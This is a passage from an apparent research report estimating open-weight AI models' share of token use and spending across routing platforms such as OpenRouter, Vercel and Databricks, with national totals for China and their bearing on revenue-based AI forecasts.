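The paper's separate estimate of the value that open models already provided is much smaller. Nagle and Yue estimate that if users of open models had been forced to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, their combined bills would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's total revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. The increase is small because few people used open models and because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, were also cheap. Customers could therefore have made part of the $24.8 billion saving by moving from an old closed model to a newer,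 cheaper one.

The paper is weak evidence that revenue missed much AI use in 2025. Open models had only a fifth of the tokens and 4% of the spending on OpenRouter, even though its customers were unusually willing to try them. The paper is stronger evidence that revenue could miss much more use later. If customers made the switch that Nagle and Yue describe, closed developers would lose more than 70% of their sales on OpenRouter while the amount of AI work stayed the same, and a forecaster who looked only at revenue would wrongly conclude that AI use had collapsed.

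### Whether equal scores mean equal usefulness

All of this depends on test scores fairly measuring what a model is worth to its users, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Nagle and Yue ran their exercise on one test at a time, so it could replace Claude Sonnet 4 with an open model that answered science questions better, even if the customer wanted a program written. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that many of the closed models' most impressive advantages feel "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks".

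Newer tests support Lambert. By September 2026 the best open model was within three points of the closed leader on a general index, according to Mozilla. But on professional work graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm with long case files would have good reason to pay more for Gemini.

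Customers' behaviour is also evidence. OpenRouter users kept paying for Claude, although switching models there takes little effort and many of them are programmers who can judge the results themselves. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing very fast since then, with cheaper open models on sale throughout. Some of those customers may be inattentive or cautious, but it is hard to believe that most of them are paying several times too much for no benefit.

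Nagle and Yue accept that unmeasured quality may explain part of the puzzle. They also list reasons that have little to do with the model: the effort of rewriting prompts, a preference for an established supplier that can be held responsible, and the mistaken belief that using an open model exposes a firm's data. The mix of reasons matters for timelines because revenue is a good measure of ability if customers pay more for better work, but it overstates the closed models' lead if they pay for a trusted name and a contract.

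### Lambert's forecast of a larger, scattered market

Lambert expects open models to eventually win a bigger share of the money. In a 2026 essay for Interconnects, he predicts two markets. People who do complex work with AI agents will always pay for the best model, because a small improvement in their output is worth more than the subscription. He expects this to make OpenAI and Anthropic worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion each in five to ten years.

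The other market consists of firms that need a model to do one narrow job well enough. They test a few open models, adapt one that passes and then leave it alone, because setting it up again would be expensive. Different companies train the model, customise it, host it and supply the software around it, and competition at each stage keeps prices low. Lambert thinks the combined value of this market will "dramatically exceed" that of OpenAI and Anthropic together. By his own valuations, that means more than $4 trillion.

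If Lambert is right, a forecaster who adds up the revenue of a few famous companies will miss most of the AI economy. But the essay is a prediction and includes no estimate of the open market's present size. Lambert concedes that many businesses want to switch to open models but cannot, because today's open models fail too often on unfamiliar tasks, and that the open market will take far longer to develop. Low prices also limit the open market's revenue, since at the 2025 price gap open models would need about six times as many tokens as closed ones to bring in the same amount.

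Half of Lambert's argument supports the view that frontier-lab revenue tracks what the best AI can do. But if Lambert is right, that revenue would be a poor guide to how far AI has spread through ordinary businesses, which matters to anyone who defines transformative AI by its economic effect.

### Mozilla's claim about present use

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open source, published the first edition of its report in July 2026 and announced that open models "power roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but take only 4% of the revenue. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, went further in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, describing that share as a third of the world's AI work.

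Nobody has measured how much work AI does worldwide. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that the report's usage data come from OpenRouter. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, dates open models' one-third share of tokens to late 2025, but their 4% share of revenue to May through September of that year, when they had only a fifth of the tokens. If open tokens still cost 16% as much as closed ones in late 2025, a third of the tokens would have brought in about 7% of the revenue. The 4%, the sixfold price gap and a $24.8 billion saving that Mozilla also reports all match Nagle and Yue's results, so they do not count as separate evidence.

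Use of open models has grown since then, which strengthens Mozilla's case. According to NeuronFeed's summary of a later version of the report, open-weight models accounted for most of the production tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026. Until then, Mozilla had acknowledged that closed models still led on the number of requests, because open models did much of their work in long agent tasks that use many tokens. In August DeepSeek overtook Google on requests as well, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. On Vercel's AI Gateway, another routing platform, open-weight models had 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

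Mozilla attributes the missing money to closed developers selling a harness along with the model. The harness is the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do. Krikorian argues that a closed harness makes money by being hard to leave, and that an open one cannot make money this way. If so, some frontier-lab revenue comes from locked-in customers, and that revenue would overstate how much better the closed models are.

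Open models may also reduce what the laboratories earn from customers who use only closed models. Shrivastava reports Mozilla's finding that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to mid-2026. Mozilla gives much of the credit to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek, whose low prices forced competitors to cut theirs. A firm that kept buying the same amount of GPT-4-quality text from OpenAI would now add a fiftieth as much to OpenAI's revenue. Better chips and smaller models would have lowered prices anyway, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall is due to open competition. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably hold down closed prices, but they could not rule out other explanations.

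None of these authors forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. The software studies cover economic statistics, Nagle and Yue write about competition between AI companies, and Mozilla writes about who controls the technology. Lambert comes closest, since he expects fast progress from both open and closed developers and thinks people exaggerate when they claim that self-improving AI will put the closed laboratories permanently out of reach. But he gives no date and does not discuss using revenue to estimate one. Anyone who uses this evidence against Larsen or Erdil has to work out separately whether the missing use means transformative AI is nearer or further away.

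## How much traffic on routing platforms goes to open-weight models

Mozilla's estimate that open models do a third of AI work is now well out of date. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of tokens on its platform in the week of 1 December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. By late 2026, frontier-lab revenue therefore left out at least three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter, but perhaps only about a quarter of the spending.

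Routing platforms offer the best measurements of open-weight use because they carry both open and closed models and log every request. OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks have all published open-weight shares, though each counts something slightly different.

### What each platform counts

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the thirteen months to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They used OpenRouter's logs, which record the model, the company that ran it, and the number of input and output tokens for each request, but they never saw the text itself. Open models, which they defined as those with publicly available weights, reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, up from the fifth that Nagle and Yue had found over the summer.

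OpenRouter's 2026 study covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens starts at 31%, close to where it ended in the earlier study, so the two studies probably define open models the same way.

Vercel, which sells hosting and tools to web developers, publishes a monthly index of the traffic on its AI Gateway. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the index's open-weight shares of tokens and spending cover only four laboratories that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, all Chinese. The shares leave out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and apparently also Moonshot's Kimi models when another company runs them. Vercel calls this method conservative.

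Vercel estimates spending by valuing every request at the developer's published list price, because some customers pay model developers directly through their own accounts. This overstates spending by customers who negotiated discounts.

Databricks sells data and AI software to large companies, whose requests to models can pass through its Unity Gateway. Databricks counts Z.ai's GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma as open-weight, and Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as proprietary. Its chart comparing the two groups covers only models that Databricks hosts, while the index's other charts include requests that the gateway forwards to outside providers. If a bank uses Claude through its own Anthropic account, those tokens are missing from the comparison. Leaving them out probably overstates the open-weight share, because a large company is more likely to have an account with Anthropic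 or OpenAI than with DeepSeek.

*Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives the chart's values as 7.3% of tokens in July 2026 and 30.9% by November. Databricks does not publish how spending splits between open-weight and proprietary models, only how it divides among the models within each group.

### A year of token and spend shares

The table below lists the published shares by date. Vercel's July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Its December 2025 and August 2026 figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). heise online (2026) reported in October that the share had passed 70% for the first time. That edition probably covers September, since each earlier one covered the month before.

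OpenRouter's shares for March and June come from a public tracker, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily counts for the ten largest laboratories. The tracker classifies whole laboratories rather than individual models, so a company that releases both kinds, such as Google, is counted as entirely open-weight or entirely proprietary.

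| Period | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | About a third | – |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | OpenRouter | 31% | – |
| December 2025 | Vercel | Under 10% | – |
| March 2026 | OpenRouter, ten largest laboratories | 40% | – |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11%, later revised to 13% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Just under 4% |
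| Mid-June 2026 | OpenRouter, ten largest laboratories | 60% | – |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| July 2026 | Databricks | 7.3% | – |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 (probably) | Vercel | Over 70% | – |
| Early November 2026 | Databricks | 30.9% | – |
| Week of 9 November 2026 | OpenRouter | 73% | – |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | A little over 25% |

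*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the revised April figure. Vercel warns that it may revise figures for earlier months as it updates its data and methods. A two-point revision is small compared with a rise of more than forty points in four months.

Closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 69% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 22% in the week of 23 November 2026, but their use grew fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion. Open-weight use grew more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens to 195 trillion, and total traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion. Most of the open-weight traffic is new use rather than traffic that closed models once had, though closed models might have grown faster without cheap competition.

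### Why tokens and money diverge

The most obvious reason is that open-weight tokens are cheap. Vaughan-Nichols calculates from Vercel's August figures that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model.

Prices also vary widely among open-weight models. DeepSeek accounted for most of the open-weight gain in tokens since April and handled a quarter of Vercel's tokens in July, yet its share of spending barely moved. The gain in open-weight spending since April came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Nearly all of July's growth in that spending came from their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Both companies designed these models for long tasks carried out by AI agents.

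Closed developers have the same split within their own sales. Kitson reports that in the first half of September, two expensive OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on Vercel but 71% of the spending. The cheap Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens as those two for a ninth of the money. Part of the gap between open and closed models therefore comes from the difference between cheap models used for bulk work and expensive models used for difficult work. Most of the bulk work has gone to open-weight models.

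Agents widen the gap. They are programs that call a model many times to finish one task, using tools such as a file editor or web search between calls. The model keeps no information between calls, so the agent has to resend its instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far each time.

Suppose an agent that fixes a software bug starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. It takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and a tool returns 700. The last request contains 109,000 tokens of input. The platform counts about 6 million tokens across all 100 requests, although the agent handled only 110,000 tokens of distinct text.

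Caching makes the 6 million tokens cost the customer far less than they normally would. A model has to process the whole input before it can write anything, but the company running it can store the results and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. It then charges a lower price for the repeated part. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs on average nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. At those ratios, caching cuts the cost of the bug fix to about a sixth of what it would be if the customer paid the full input price at every step.

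OpenRouter's data look much like this example. In October the average agentic request had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request, and 99% of agents' tokens were input. Agentic conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6 for human ones.

To separate the two kinds of traffic, OpenRouter scores each API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself, on seven signals. These include how often the key's requests use tools and how much time passes between requests. The labels describe how a key behaves, so a person may still be closely supervising an "agentic" key.

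Agentic keys accounted for 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, but they made up 54% of spending and 21% of requests in the latter month. OpenRouter dates the change to early 2026, when few models could work on their own for long. It says open-weight models took over much of this traffic later in the year as they improved.

Caching affects the open-weight share because agents moved to open-weight models. It lowers the cost of closed models too, so it would not change either share if agents used open and closed models in equal proportion. In the week of 5 January, the price per million tokens was $1.00 on agentic keys and $0.82 on human keys. By the week of 9 November, the agentic price had fallen 88% to $0.12, while the human price had halved to $0.41. Much of the growth in open-weight tokens is therefore probably text that agents are resending, at some of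 the lowest prices on the market.

This makes token share a doubtful measure of how much work open models do. If the bug-fixing agent carried half as much history from step to step, it would use far fewer tokens and still fix the same bug. Open models' share of completed tasks is probably well below 78%, though nobody has counted tasks. Their share of spending understates their work, because a task that a cheap model does well counts for less than the same task done by an expensive one.

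From early January to late November, OpenRouter customers' paid token use grew 52-fold and their spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84%. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending at the end of the period, so spending on them must have grown at least sixfold, compared with growth of a little over fourfold in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate since the start of the year. Frontier laboratories' revenue from OpenRouter's customers thus kept growing even though most of the platform's tokens went to other developers' models.

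That may be starting to change. OpenRouter notes that weekly spending has not kept pace with token use since early October, and suggests that customers may have begun to manage their AI costs more closely.

The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel found that the price would have stayed roughly flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Vercel uses list prices, so its method would miss any private discounts, which could also have lowered the price.

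### What distorts the counts

Some of the tokens are free. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December put a free version of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra in ninth place, with 4.56 trillion tokens. Those tokens raise the open-weight share of use but not its share of spending. Free tokens cannot explain much of the year's growth, though, because paid tokens grew faster than the total. Paid tokens grew 52-fold in under eleven months, while all tokens grew about 46-fold over nearly twelve.

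A single model can also account for much of a week's traffic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, down 28% from the week before, which implies about 108 trillion in late November. The late November figure was more than two-fifths of OpenRouter's traffic when the open-weight share reached 78%. Without this model, the share would have been about 61%, still a majority but close to the tracker's figure for June. A fair part of the autumn's rise may therefore depend on this model's price and popularity.

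New releases cause shorter swings. Traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash, which came out in November, fell 65% in a week, to 8.55 trillion tokens. The drop of roughly 16 trillion tokens was about three times OpenRouter's total weekly traffic a year earlier. Figures for a single day can be even more misleading. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced a record open-weight share of 62% for 22 August, six points above the figure for the month.

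A model's unavailability can also affect the monthly figures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later because of a US export-control directive. The model was unavailable for the rest of June, then accounted for 13.2% of spending on Vercel in July. Closed models already made up about 96% of spending in June, so Fable 5 could hardly have raised that share had it remained available, but it might have added some closed-model tokens.

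Press reports based on the rankings often cover only the most popular models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that six of the top nine models in the week to 22 November were Chinese, with 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models had 19 trillion. The six Chinese models had 85% of the top nine's traffic, but 53% of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled that week. Nearly 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine.

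Yicai's count by country also measures the open-weight share poorly. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, other open models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%. The remaining 3% or so must have gone to closed Chinese models. A count of Chinese models would have included that 3% and left out the non-Chinese open models, which made up about half of the open-weight share.

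Those averages are also a little misleading, because they give a quiet week in late 2024 the same weight as a busy one a year later. Over the whole period, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot handled 23.3 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens that went to the ten largest open-weight developers. That is more than two-thirds of the group's traffic, compared with about half in the weekly averages.

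Some models cannot be classified as open-weight or closed. One, Tinsel Alpha, handled 686 billion tokens in its first week in early December, and its developer was listed only as "stealth". OpenRouter's study counted 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November, but the figures Yicai took from OpenRouter's rankings imply about 194 trillion. The study and the rankings evidently count tokens by different rules, so any calculation that combines them, including the 61% above, is approximate.

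The numbers also go out of date quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that in Vercel's November data a model's half-life was six weeks and most traffic went to models less than two months old. Lambert, who maintains a dashboard of open-model data, calls measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). That is fair for any one week's share, but the rise over the whole year is too large, and appears on too many platforms, to be explained by these distortions.

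### Why the platforms disagree

In July 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, 36% on Vercel and 7.3% on Databricks. By early November, their share on Databricks had reached 30.9%, still less than half of OpenRouter's 73%.

Vercel reports a lower open-weight share than OpenRouter partly because it counts only four laboratories. Models from those four handled 17.7 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten largest open-weight developers in the year to November 2025. Vercel's definition would have cut OpenRouter's open-weight share roughly in half that year. The effect is smaller now because the four laboratories have pulled ahead of other open developers. In the week to 7 December 2026, six of OpenRouter's ten most-used models came from them, and those six handled 117 trillion of the top ten's 147 trillion tokens.

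Timing also affects the comparison, because Vercel's open-weight share rose twenty points between July and August and at least fourteen more by the next edition. At that rate, two platforms following the same path a month apart would have very different shares. Vercel's "over 70%" is close to OpenRouter's share for early November, so the two may already have nearly converged.

Much of DeepSeek's growth on Vercel came from consumer apps. Google handled 57% of personal-assistant tokens in June, but in July its share fell by more than half while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Businesses adopted open-weight models more slowly. In June, open-weight models already handled 29% of all tokens on Vercel, by a count that excluded Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. Yet even with those models included, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production. A minority of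 heavy users must therefore have produced most of the open-weight traffic.

Databricks draws its data from large companies, which probably explains most of its lower share. Its definition of open-weight models cannot explain the gap, because it includes Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma, which Vercel's shares leave out. Counting the traffic that Databricks' gateway sends to outside providers would probably lower its open-weight share further. Large companies may prefer suppliers they already have contracts with, need more time to approve a Chinese model, or give models harder work. In coding, the largest use on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of July's tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money.

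## Whether routing platforms represent the whole market

News outlets sometimes present OpenRouter's traffic as the whole world's. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, wrote that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 October. *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026), from the Chinese financial website 东方财富网, gave 252 trillion as the global total for the last full week of November. Both totals cover only OpenRouter. China alone used more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV in 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. At that rate, China would use 172 trillion tokens in about eight hours.

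OpenRouter says it "isn't the whole market", so open-weight models' 78% share of its tokens could be far from their share of all tokens. The difference depends on how unusual OpenRouter's customers are, how small a part of the market they make up, and what everyone else uses.

### Who uses a router, and who does not

A router mainly helps people who use many models. Constellation Research cites Vercel's finding that teams sending 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while teams sending more than 10 million used 35. A firm that has settled on Claude has little need for a router and can send its requests straight to Anthropic. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, gives this as the reason OpenRouter's traffic leans towards open models.

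A popular open-weight model has many competing sellers, and a router saves customers the trouble of comparing them. There is little to compare with a closed model. For this reason too, router traffic would probably lean towards open-weight models even if router customers had the same preferences as everyone else.

Several large kinds of use hardly ever pass through a router, including chat, coding agents that the laboratories sell directly, and requests that large companies send under contract to a model developer or cloud company. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, and cites Comscore's estimate that ChatGPT and Gemini together received 80% of US prompts to seven leading assistants in June. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) puts spending on the laboratories' coding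 agents at $24 billion, up from $1 billion a year earlier.

Free apps are also missing, including some very large ones. ByteDance's Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users, but in the first half of 2026 it took in less than a million yuan (about $140,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to another Chinese outlet cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

Most of this use is on closed models, so a forecaster who generalises from OpenRouter will tend to overstate the open-weight share. But routers also miss a lot of open-weight use. Constellation Research reported in August that Fireworks, an inference provider, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or 280 trillion a week. That is more than OpenRouter's entire weekly traffic three months later. Together AI, a competitor, was serving more than 400 trillion a month. Some of these tokens may have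 come through OpenRouter. But few of Fireworks' tokens can have, because over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on a customer's own data, and there would be no reason to offer those models to other customers on a public router.

### Published token totals

TBPN Digest put OpenRouter at 1–2% of the world's tokens in February 2026 but gave no source or calculation. Companies and governments have published totals that allow a rough check of this estimate. The table converts each total to tokens per week.

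| Count | Date | Tokens per week | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 250 trillion | Requests through one router |
| Google, API | Third quarter of 2026 | About 320 trillion | Requests from other companies' software to Google's own models |
| Google, everything | October 2025 | About 300 trillion | Google's AI products and its API |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | About 60 trillion | Requests from other companies' software |
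| Microsoft | First quarter of 2025 | About 8 trillion | Requests to models on its AI platform |
| ByteDance, Doubao | June 2026 | 1,260 trillion | ByteDance's own apps and its business customers |
| China, National Data Administration | March 2026 | 980 trillion | Average daily use nationwide |
| China, CCID | June 2026 | 1,225 trillion | Average daily use nationwide |
| China, CCTV | June 2026 | 3,500 trillion | Average daily use nationwide |

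These counts measure different things, and adding them would count some tokens twice. Google's API total excludes the Gemini app and the AI answers in its search results. Its total for all products includes them, but The Decoder argues that this larger number mostly reflects computing effort rather than how much people use the products. The totals from OpenAI and Microsoft are too old to compare with November 2026 but are still useful for late 2025, when OpenAI's API alone handled about eleven times as many tokens as OpenRouter.

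ByteDance's count may include more than text. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports the company's count of 180 trillion tokens a day and lists AI video among the causes of the growth. Most of the tokens probably come from ByteDance's own apps. The same article puts calls to models on China's public clouds at 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, of which ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5%, or about 2.6 trillion a day. Doubao models were processing around 17 trillion a day by the middle of that year, so cloud customers perhaps accounted for a sixth of the total.

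No comparable total is available for Alibaba. The research firm IDC put Alibaba's cloud company at 46.6% of China's market for hosted language models in October, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026), but that share does not give a token count.

The Chinese national totals are the largest and the hardest to trust. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports National Data Administration figures in which daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and passed 140 trillion in March 2026. CCTV's figure of 500 trillion for June would mean use grew by 40% in the first three months of 2026 and by more than 250% in the next three.

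CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, gave a much lower figure for the same month, more than 175 trillion tokens a day, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). This fits the earlier trend far better, but it is less than ByteDance reported for Doubao alone, so CCID must be leaving out something that ByteDance includes. This may be the use of a company's models inside its own products. China has no settled way of counting tokens. The head of the National Data Administration said in late November that the agency would improve its standards for metering them, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

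### OpenRouter's part of the total

June is the fairest month to compare, because several of the totals date from about then. OpenRouter handled 46.7 trillion tokens in the week of 15 June, according to *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (袁, 2026). Google's API was handling about 220 trillion a week that quarter. If CCTV's total for China is right, OpenRouter had 1.2% of the combined total for OpenRouter, Google's API and China. If the forecaster distrusts CCTV's figure and counts only Doubao for China, OpenRouter's share was 3%.

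Both percentages are too high because they leave out ChatGPT, Claude, Google's own products and every other provider. TBPN Digest's figure of 1–2% was therefore about right for the first half of 2026, whatever its source.

The earlier estimate of OpenRouter's share of world token use is probably too low now, because its traffic grew more than fivefold between mid-June and late November, while traffic on Google's API grew by about 40% in a quarter. Nobody has published a newer total for China than June's 500 trillion tokens a day, and 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave that as the latest figure on 17 November. Using that figure, OpenRouter's 250 trillion tokens a week would be 6% of the November total for OpenRouter, Google's API and China. The true share is lower, because Chinese use has surely grown since June and the missing providers are large. It would be 2% if the world used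 12,500 trillion tokens a week, about three times the total of these three counts, which is quite possible. A range of 2% to 6% seems reasonable.

### The arithmetic of a small sample

Let w be the routers' part of all tokens. The open-weight share of the whole market is then a weighted average:

overall open share = w × (open share on routers) + (1 − w) × (open share elsewhere)

If routers handle 2% of all AI use and 78% of that use is open-weight, they contribute about 1.6 percentage points to the open-weight share of the whole market. If 10% of the remaining use is open-weight, it contributes another 9.8 points, for a total of about 11%. If 30% of the remaining use is open-weight, the total is about 31%.

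| Routers' part of all tokens | Total if the rest is 10% open | Total if the rest is 30% open |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 31% |
| 6% | 14% | 33% |

Tripling w, the routers' part of the market, changes the estimate by two or three percentage points. The open-weight share on routers matters even less. If open-weight models still had only 31% of OpenRouter's tokens, as they did in December 2025, the total would fall by less than one point with w at 2%. The rise in that share since then is the most dramatic trend in the data on open-weight models, but it has almost no direct effect on an estimate for the whole market.

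The trend could still be a leading indicator. Router customers can switch models in minutes, and other companies may follow once their contracts expire and their security teams approve the new models. Databricks' figures fit that pattern, with large companies moving the same way several months later. But this is a prediction about the rest of the market, so it needs evidence from outside the routers.

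### Large companies

Menlo Ventures provides the most direct evidence on companies. In its November 2026 study, open-source models made up 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. If "usage" means tokens, tokens from open models cost about 18% as much as tokens from closed models, close to the 16% that Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter in 2025.

Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and at the top of the study's web page it congratulates Anthropic on its stock listing. A reader might reasonably suspect Menlo of overstating Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs, which it puts at 55%. There is less reason to suspect its figure for the open-source share, which it reports rose by almost three-quarters. Databricks' data also offer some support, since Menlo's spending estimates run to September and its 19% falls between the shares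 Databricks found in July and early November. If large companies have kept moving as fast as Databricks' customers, 19% is already out of date.

People cite a different Menlo figure as evidence that open models hardly matter. In *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article on the World Economic Forum's site, Hrant Kostanyan wrote, citing Menlo's 2025 report, that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of model APIs. Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight model developer Reflection, used the figure to warn about concentration. Menlo's 2026 study gives the previous year's shares as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. These add up to 88%, but the study describes them as shares of API spending, not use.

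Shares of spending and usage can differ widely when prices differ this much. If the other 12% of spending had all gone on open-weight tokens at 16% of the closed price, those tokens would have made up 46% of the total. But Menlo put open-source usage at 11% that year, so much of the remaining money must have gone to other closed models or to more expensive open ones. The 88% is also out of date. In Menlo's newer count, the same three companies take 95% of enterprise API spending, even though the open-source share of usage has risen.

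Menlo studies what companies buy, so its 19% does not cover consumers. Outside China, most people who use AI assistants use ChatGPT, Gemini or another closed one. Leaving routers aside, the open-weight share of all use outside China is therefore probably lower than the share among companies.

### Use inside China

China matters most for the total because it may account for more than half of the world's tokens, but OpenRouter's rankings are a poor guide to what people there use. The claim in 袁's article that DeepSeek's V4 Flash is the most-used model "at home" is based on OpenRouter data, which show only what OpenRouter's customers choose.

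The most-used models in China may well be closed. Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day were 36% of CCTV's national total for June, and ByteDance sells its main Doubao models without releasing the weights. If ByteDance and CCTV count tokens the same way, at most 64% of Chinese tokens could have come from open-weight models. If CCID's lower total is more accurate, the limit is below 64%.

The other 64% mixes open and closed models, and nobody has separated them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their main models. Alibaba releases many Qwen models but keeps some of its strongest closed, and its cloud sells both kinds. Sorting by company no longer helps much either. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao now also offers Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, each using up a customer's allowance at a different rate. A count of the app's users or revenue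 would therefore combine open and closed models.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nothing from either open-weight or closed Chinese models, so the split between the two matters little for judging frontier-lab revenue. Closed Chinese models may account for more of the missing tokens than open-weight models do elsewhere. The open-weight traffic on OpenRouter in late November and all the traffic that Fireworks and Together AI reported in August come to at most about 570 trillion tokens a week. Doubao handled more than twice that in June.

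### A range for the whole market

An estimate for the whole market has to combine three groups whose sizes and open-weight shares are mostly guesses. The table assumes that China accounts for 60% of all tokens and routers for 4%.

| Group | Part of all tokens | Open-weight share, low | Open-weight share, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Routers | 4% | 78% | 78% |
| Everyone else | 36% | 10% | 25% |
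| Whole market | 100% | 19% | 42% |

The high figure for China assumes that Doubao has 36% of the tokens and that open-weight models have 78% of the rest, the same share as on OpenRouter. The low figure assumes that open-weight models have a little under a third of the rest. For the rest of the world, the low figure gives heavy weight to closed chat apps, and the high figure assumes that the rise since Menlo's study has spread well beyond large companies.

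Open-weight models probably produced between a fifth and two-fifths of the tokens counted in late 2026, far below their share on OpenRouter but well above their share of spending. Changing the estimate of China's part of the total to 40% or 75% would move either end of the range by at most five points. Counting self-hosted use, which no token total includes, would raise the share. The biggest unknown is the split between open and closed models at Alibaba and the other large Chinese companies, and data on it would narrow the range far more than another year of router rankings.

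## What downloads, surveys and hardware show about self-hosted use

A firm that self-hosts pays no per-token fees, but it leaves other evidence of its use. It has to get the weights and needs chips to run them, and its managers may answer a survey or talk to a reporter. This evidence puts only loose bounds on estimates of self-hosting.

*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that most open weights come from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 3 million models and that Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Hugging Face publishes a download count for every model, and most claims about the popularity of open models start from those counts.

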